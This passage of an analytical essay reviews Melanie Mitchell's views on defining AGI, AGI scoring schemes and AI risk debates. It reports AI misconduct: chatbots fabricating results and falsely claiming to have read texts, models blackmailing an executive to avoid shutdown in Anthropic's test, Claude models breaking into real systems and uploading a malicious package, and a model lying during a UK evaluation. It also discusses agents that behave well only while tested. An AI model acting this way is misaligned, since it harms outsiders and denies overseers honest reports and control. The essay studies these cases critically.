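This is compatible with the goal-based definition of intelligence, but not with ranking every system on a single scale. A system could be far better than people at mathematics and worse than a child at something else, and there might be no fact about which is more intelligent overall. Anyone who calls a machine "a thousand times more intelligent than we are" therefore has to specify which abilities they mean.

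### Bowen Xu's reply

Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, translated the essay into Chinese and wrote a response dated March 23, 2024, two days after the essay appeared. Xu agreed that the field lacks a clear definition but denied that this makes the term meaningless. Researchers chose the word "general" to set themselves apart from colleagues who built systems for one task. It meant "general-purpose," and Xu thinks most AGI researchers would agree that it never meant superintelligence.

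Xu's main complaint was that Mitchell had relied on famous companies and papers and neglected the researchers who had worked on AGI for years. In those researchers' work, an AGI system has limited resources and many goals, which may conflict. Nobody fixes the goals in advance, and the system learns what they mean from its surroundings. Xu concluded that the paper-clip story does not apply to AGI. That holds for the systems Xu describes, but a company could build a powerful system that pursues a single goal, and it would be no less dangerous if Xu declined to call it AGI.

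Xu's answer about bodies is stronger. A system may learn everything through one body and still have a general way of learning that would work in areas new to it. Xu also argues that the concept of intelligence covers people, animals, swarms and perhaps aliens, so it has to leave out biological detail. But Xu reads Mitchell as arguing that machines can't be intelligent at all, whereas Mitchell only reports doubts about machines without bodies.

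A month later, in *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), Xu defined AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computing resources and follows certain principles. An open environment may change in ways the system's experience has not prepared it for. Learning is essential on this account, so a calculator has no intelligence, and typical machine-learning systems have it only until training ends and they stop learning. A language model could therefore prove a famous theorem and still not qualify, unless what it picks up during a conversation counts as learning. Xu leaves the "certain principles" open because researchers disagree about them. The consensus therefore depends partly on setting that disagreement aside.

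### Attempts to measure AGI

Others have tried to settle what AGI means by making it measurable. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed six levels of performance, from "No AI" to "Superhuman," and rated narrow and general systems separately, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* and produced a percentage score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They chose ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from a century of statistical work on which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. They gave each ability a maximum of 10 points and adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

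| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more useful than the total, which depends heavily on Hendrycks and colleagues' choice to weight all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 90% on the first four rows alone and 35% on the other six. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this arbitrariness, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of it. They recommend reporting the whole profile, and warn that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. GPT-5 could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next, and they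 describe how long inputs and search tools can hide this weakness without fixing it. Their project page gives no scores for newer models, so GPT-5's total of 57% describes AI as it was in 2025.

Borrowing the abilities from people is also a problem. Human test scores fall into these ten groups because of how human minds work, and a machine's strengths may group differently. A test that indicates a broad ability in people may therefore measure something much narrower in a machine.

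Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties rather than giving it a single total. The ten include learning and social cognition, which readers of Mitchell's essay might look for. Testers would give the system private tasks in varied formats, have outsiders check the results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system beats at each faculty. The team includes Shane Legg, whose 2007 formula expressed intelligence as a single number.

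Much of this matches Mitchell's advice on testing, but she wants testers to investigate how a system gets its answers, which the team deliberately doesn't do. The team has published profiles only of imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties, including social cognition.

Their comparison with humans also shows how hard "human-level" is to define. One milestone they describe is a system that beats the median person at all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,024 would reach that milestone. They are not independent, so more people would reach it, but most would still fail. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to name a fixed standard.

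### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that standards like these are too demanding, because no individual person can do everything and so a machine doesn't need to either. According to Johnson, writing for their university, they look for strong performance across several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, followed by expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and then revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

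They also respond to the objections that Mitchell's essay raises. They argue that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also argue that a system that acts only when asked can still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi. The Hawking example is weaker than it looks, because he had a body and spent his early life moving around in the world. It shows that people can stay intelligent after losing physical abilities, but the claim Mitchell reports is about how intelligence develops.

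Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous found other weaknesses. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then accuse people who include physical skills of human-centered bias. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behavior, because an enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any written test without being intelligent. His example shows that behavior can't be the definition of intelligence, but it is less convincing as an objection to current models, because AI has since solved the unit distance problem, whose answer was unknown and so couldn't have been stored. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the argument for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

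That slip matters because Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of 57% only four months earlier. The two groups mostly disagree about what to count. Chen and colleagues emphasize areas close to those in which GPT-5 did best, while Hendrycks and colleagues give storing memories as much weight as mathematics. Mitchell's claim that the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" is unsettled has held up well, even though the systems have improved a great deal.

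Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as a guiding aim. One definition they include comes from a reported agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A goal that can mean either a humanlike mind or a sum of money doesn't help researchers decide what to study, and "a model that remembers what it learned last week" would be a better one. Even without the term, though, people would still want to know how much of human work and thought machines can take over.

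Mitchell has since put more weight on the social part of her argument. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), she agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that people are often not very general. She thinks our generality comes more from our "social embedding" than from our individual intelligence. She called herself agnostic on whether intelligence needs a body, but was sure that having one makes learning more efficient. If she is right about social embedding, comparing a machine with people who work alone leaves out most of what makes people general. A model may likewise be able to do much more when it works with people, tools and other models than it can by itself.

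## What the essays imply for near-term and catastrophic risk

People already rely on AI systems every day, even though the meaning of AGI is unsettled. In her 2023 essay, Mitchell treated these systems' poor understanding as a safety problem in itself. Besides the car that braked for a billboard, she cited translation software that gets the meaning wrong in high-stakes settings such as asylum cases, and medical systems that learn the wrong patterns from their data. These are near-term risks, meaning harms from AI systems already in use or close to it. She concluded that AI needs deeper common sense to be trustworthy and safe, and that people need scientific tools to find out how it reaches its answers.

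Better systems don't always reduce these risks. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* records a March 2025 conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in which Mitchell pointed out that drivers keep their hands on the wheel of a bad self-driving car but come to trust a good one, until it makes a mistake. If a system gets 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, and its users check everything and catch nine of the errors, one gets through. If a better system makes only two errors but its users have stopped checking, both get through.

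It is also hard to know how much to trust an AI system. In *Jagged Intelligence*, her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell notes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but this doesn't hold for AI. Someone who sees a chatbot solve an advanced math problem will naturally trust it with an easy one, which it may get wrong.

In her interview with Riley, Mitchell traced these worries to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. He feared that people would see machines as human, trust them too much and give up control to them. She thinks this has happened, and that people are now handing over much of their thinking as well. She was also frustrated that prominent people call AI systems devious and "scheming," and that politicians believe these claims and base policy on them.

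### Chatbots that lie and blackmail

In her last column for *Science*, Mitchell had explained such behavior without attributing it to scheming. The Chinese edition of *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (Mitchell, 2025), describes a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program and returned perfectly formatted results that were all made up. In another case, a writer gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised them all, insisted that it had read every word and quoted sentences that weren't in them. When she challenged it, it admitted that it hadn't read any of the essays.

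The column's most alarming example is a test that Anthropic designed to provoke bad behavior. The model played "Alex," an AI system that read a company's email and had the goal of making American industry more competitive. The emails revealed that the chief executive planned to replace Alex with a system that had a more global outlook, and that he was having an affair that would end his marriage if exposed. Anthropic ran this and similar scenarios on several reasoning models, and according to Mitchell, the models threatened the executive in nearly all the tests to avoid being shut down.

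Mitchell doubts that the models wanted to survive and offers two simpler explanations. First, models learn from huge amounts of human writing to play whatever role a prompt sets up, and science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. Second, developers train the models further on human ratings, and because people prefer agreeable answers, the models learn to flatter and to hide failure. Anthropic itself noted that putting so much important information in the prompt may have made blackmail more likely, since a model tends to use whatever it is given.

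Her explanation implies that the threats should become rarer when the prompt looks less like a thriller, which testers can check. But it is not very reassuring about systems that can act, because a model with access to real email could send the same threat whether it was playing a part or trying to survive. Mitchell notes that blackmail had so far appeared only in tests, but warns that giving AI agents more freedom could expose more such behavior. Although she rejects fears of catastrophe, she comes close to the people who hold them in wanting AI to remain under human control at all times, and she cites a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

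### Would a more intelligent machine know what we meant?

In her 2024 essay, Mitchell discussed two thought experiments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people giving a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The AI gains control of the Earth's resources and turns everything into paper clips, because nobody told it not to. Yoshua Bengio imagined asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions weren't clear about what counts as harm.

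Mitchell answered that greater intelligence gives people "better insight into other people's intentions" and helps them foresee the effects of their actions and adjust accordingly. A machine intelligent enough to take over the world should therefore also recognize that nobody wanted it to.

The standard reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist understands his victims' wishes but doesn't try to fulfil them. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. If training had given a machine some other goal, it could likewise know that its actions would horrify its makers and still carry on.

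This reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone would make a machine safe, but it doesn't show that a machine is likely to have harmful goals. Mitchell's argument works against Bengio's story as he told it. A system able to design such a virus would surely know that mass death counts as harm, however vague the instructions were. Her own column on lying describes a more realistic danger. The writer's request to ChatGPT was clear, but training had rewarded the model for pleasing answers, and it gave those instead of honest ones.

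Her view of AI as jagged creates a further problem for the argument, because if intelligence isn't a single scale, more of it may not bring insight into other people. A system could become superb at biology or hacking while remaining poor at judging what people intend.

Mitchell supports her argument with a quotation from Katja Grace, who calls taking over the universe "entirely laughable" as a step toward almost any human goal and asks why AI goals should be different. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace's point is about how hard and expensive a takeover would be, not about insight into intentions. She writes that controlling the universe might help her find romance if it were free, but that it would be extraordinarily expensive and hard. She answers her own question by saying that people expect AI to be different because a takeover might be much easier for a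 machine. She agrees that it probably would be easier, but doubts that it would be so much easier that it became the obvious best move.

Grace went through many such gaps in the case for catastrophe and still concluded that existential risk from AI "is a reasonable concern," though she couldn't see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. Mitchell's essay gives no indication of this. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already deals with her objections, or that the objections disappear if the argument is put slightly differently.

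### Can AI improve itself?

Some forecasts of catastrophe depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and other AI systems, and each gain speeds the next. Mitchell thought an AI system probably wouldn't have easy access to its own software, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains or genes. People have instead become more capable together, by building computers, schools and libraries.

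The comparison with brains is weak because AI developers routinely copy a model, change one part and run both versions, which nobody can do with a brain. An AI system could do the same through ordinary research, by reading code, proposing a change, training a new model and measuring the result, without any special insight into its own workings. Mitchell's point about tools and institutions suggests how AI might improve, since a research laboratory is one of those institutions.

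By late 2026, AI was speeding up research on AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Well-specified tasks are only part of what researchers do, and outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

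Doubling the pace is still very far from making a machine "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are," the extreme prediction Mitchell quoted. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of a model's ability makes research r times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much work. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes d/r years, the third (d/r)² years, and so on.

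- If r is 2 and d is 1, the doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year. They never add up to more than two years, however many there are.
- If r is 2 and d is 3, they take 1, 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 years. Progress slows down even though AI keeps making research faster.

METR's estimate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow progress in either. Grace points out that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped to improve technology. The evidence from 2026 therefore undermines Mitchell's reason for doubting self-improvement, but she could still be right to doubt that it would increase intelligence by orders of magnitude.

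Grace also shares Mitchell's view that people owe their power more to society than to individual brains. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. She wouldn't expect one machine somewhat smarter than a person to match a project like the atomic bomb, which took a hundred thousand people several years. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the danger would come more from a very large number of AI systems working together than from a single very smart one, and Mitchell's emphasis on society doesn't rule that out.

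### Two papers and a debate

*Science* published the opposing case within weeks of Mitchell's essay. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (April 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that a capable enough system that learns to collect as much reward as possible over a long period would have reason to seize control of whatever supplies its reward and to stop people from interfering. Such a system might understand our intentions perfectly, so Mitchell's answer to the paper-clip story doesn't apply to their argument.

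They also doubted that testing could show that such a system was safe. A system that recognized a test could behave well until the test was over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might itself be dangerous. They therefore wanted governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Their case depends on whether training produces systems that pursue reward for its own sake over long periods, which the argument alone cannot establish.

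Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) followed in May with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They warned of social harms and malicious use as well as an irreversible loss of human control, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Mitchell had already debated some of these authors. Stuart Russell, who cowrote both papers, debated her in 2021 on whether the quest for true AI is a great existential risk, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). On June 22, 2023, she and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in the same Canadian series, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

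Von Wendt (2023) summarizes the debaters' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and admits to being heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark. In this account, Mitchell said that AI would stay below human level for a long time, that a superintelligent system would understand what we really want, and that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. LeCun thought that superintelligence was possible but that engineers would make it docile. Bengio expected superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years. Mitchell's forecast has held up least well in mathematics. By 2026 she was reporting in The Yale Review that large AI systems had earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

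Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterward the split was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for Mitchell and LeCun because the side that gains support wins. But the voting system failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many did. A three-point change could easily be noise. The headline summary in Munk Debates (2023) also reports that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but many more could have switched in both directions and canceled each other out.

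### The break-ins of 2026

Both sides can cite a series of accidents from 2026 as evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

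To someone who shares Mitchell's concerns, Claude made the reverse of the car's mistake when it took real systems for a simulation. The car had taken a picture of a sign on a billboard for a real sign. People had also set up the test badly and given the models false information, so the first remedy is careful engineering.

Someone worried about catastrophe would point out that highly capable systems crossed a boundary their operators thought was secure and harmed strangers while pursuing an assigned task. No one had given them a desire for power or an absurd goal. Cohen and colleagues had warned that testing could itself be dangerous, and in this case it was, although the models wrongly acted as if they were still in a test, rather than recognizing a test and behaving well.

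The models had evidence and discounted it, which I think supports the second reading more than the first. Better understanding might have prevented the break-ins, but so might training a model to stop whenever it is unsure whether the damage would be real. Greater skill at hacking would have made the same error worse. Still, the cases don't show that the models had a lasting goal of their own, and Anthropic was judging its own products.

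An opinion column in Newsday describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model with its guardrails removed lied while attempting a difficult task. Staff noticed the problem and shut the test down. The institute described the deception as a byproduct of the model's attempt to finish the task. Mitchell's column offers a way to explain such a lie without assuming malice, but people who supervise AI agents need honest reports from them regardless of why an agent might lie.

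### Do the two kinds of risk compete?

Mitchell's complaint about attention could be right even if existential risk is real, because legislative time and research funding are limited. Near-term and existential risks also sometimes need different remedies. A cap on the computing power used for training would do little to prevent invented legal citations, and a rule requiring lawyers to check citations wouldn't contain an agent that had escaped its test environment.

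In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell argues that how people picture AI affects which remedies they choose. Those who see it as a new tool might regulate it like cars or medical devices. Those who see it as an agent that may "go rogue" will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on computing power or compelling evidence that a system won't deceive people. The two approaches partly overlap, since regulators already demand evidence of safety before a company can sell a high-risk medical device.

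The two camps also want many of the same things. In the Princeton conversation, Narayanan compared AI testing to the car industry before independent crash tests, and Mitchell agreed that this had worked badly for cars. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also asked for outside scrutiny, and for research on making AI systems robust and understanding how they work. Mitchell's 2023 essay had called for much the same research so that people could trust ordinary AI products. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented the 2026 break-ins on either reading of them.

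The remaining dispute is over how much to do about dangers that nobody has yet seen. Mitchell objects that forecasts about AGI rest mostly on intuition, and she wants a science of intelligence to replace that intuition. Cohen and colleagues answer, in effect, that for some systems the decisive evidence might come too late to use. More research can narrow this disagreement, but people also have to decide how much other benefit to give up for safety.

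Neither Mitchell nor her opponents credit her two essays with changing any law or policy, and no documented case is known. Mitchell told Riley that more famous people get much more attention, even when she thinks they are wrong, and that it is hard to be heard.
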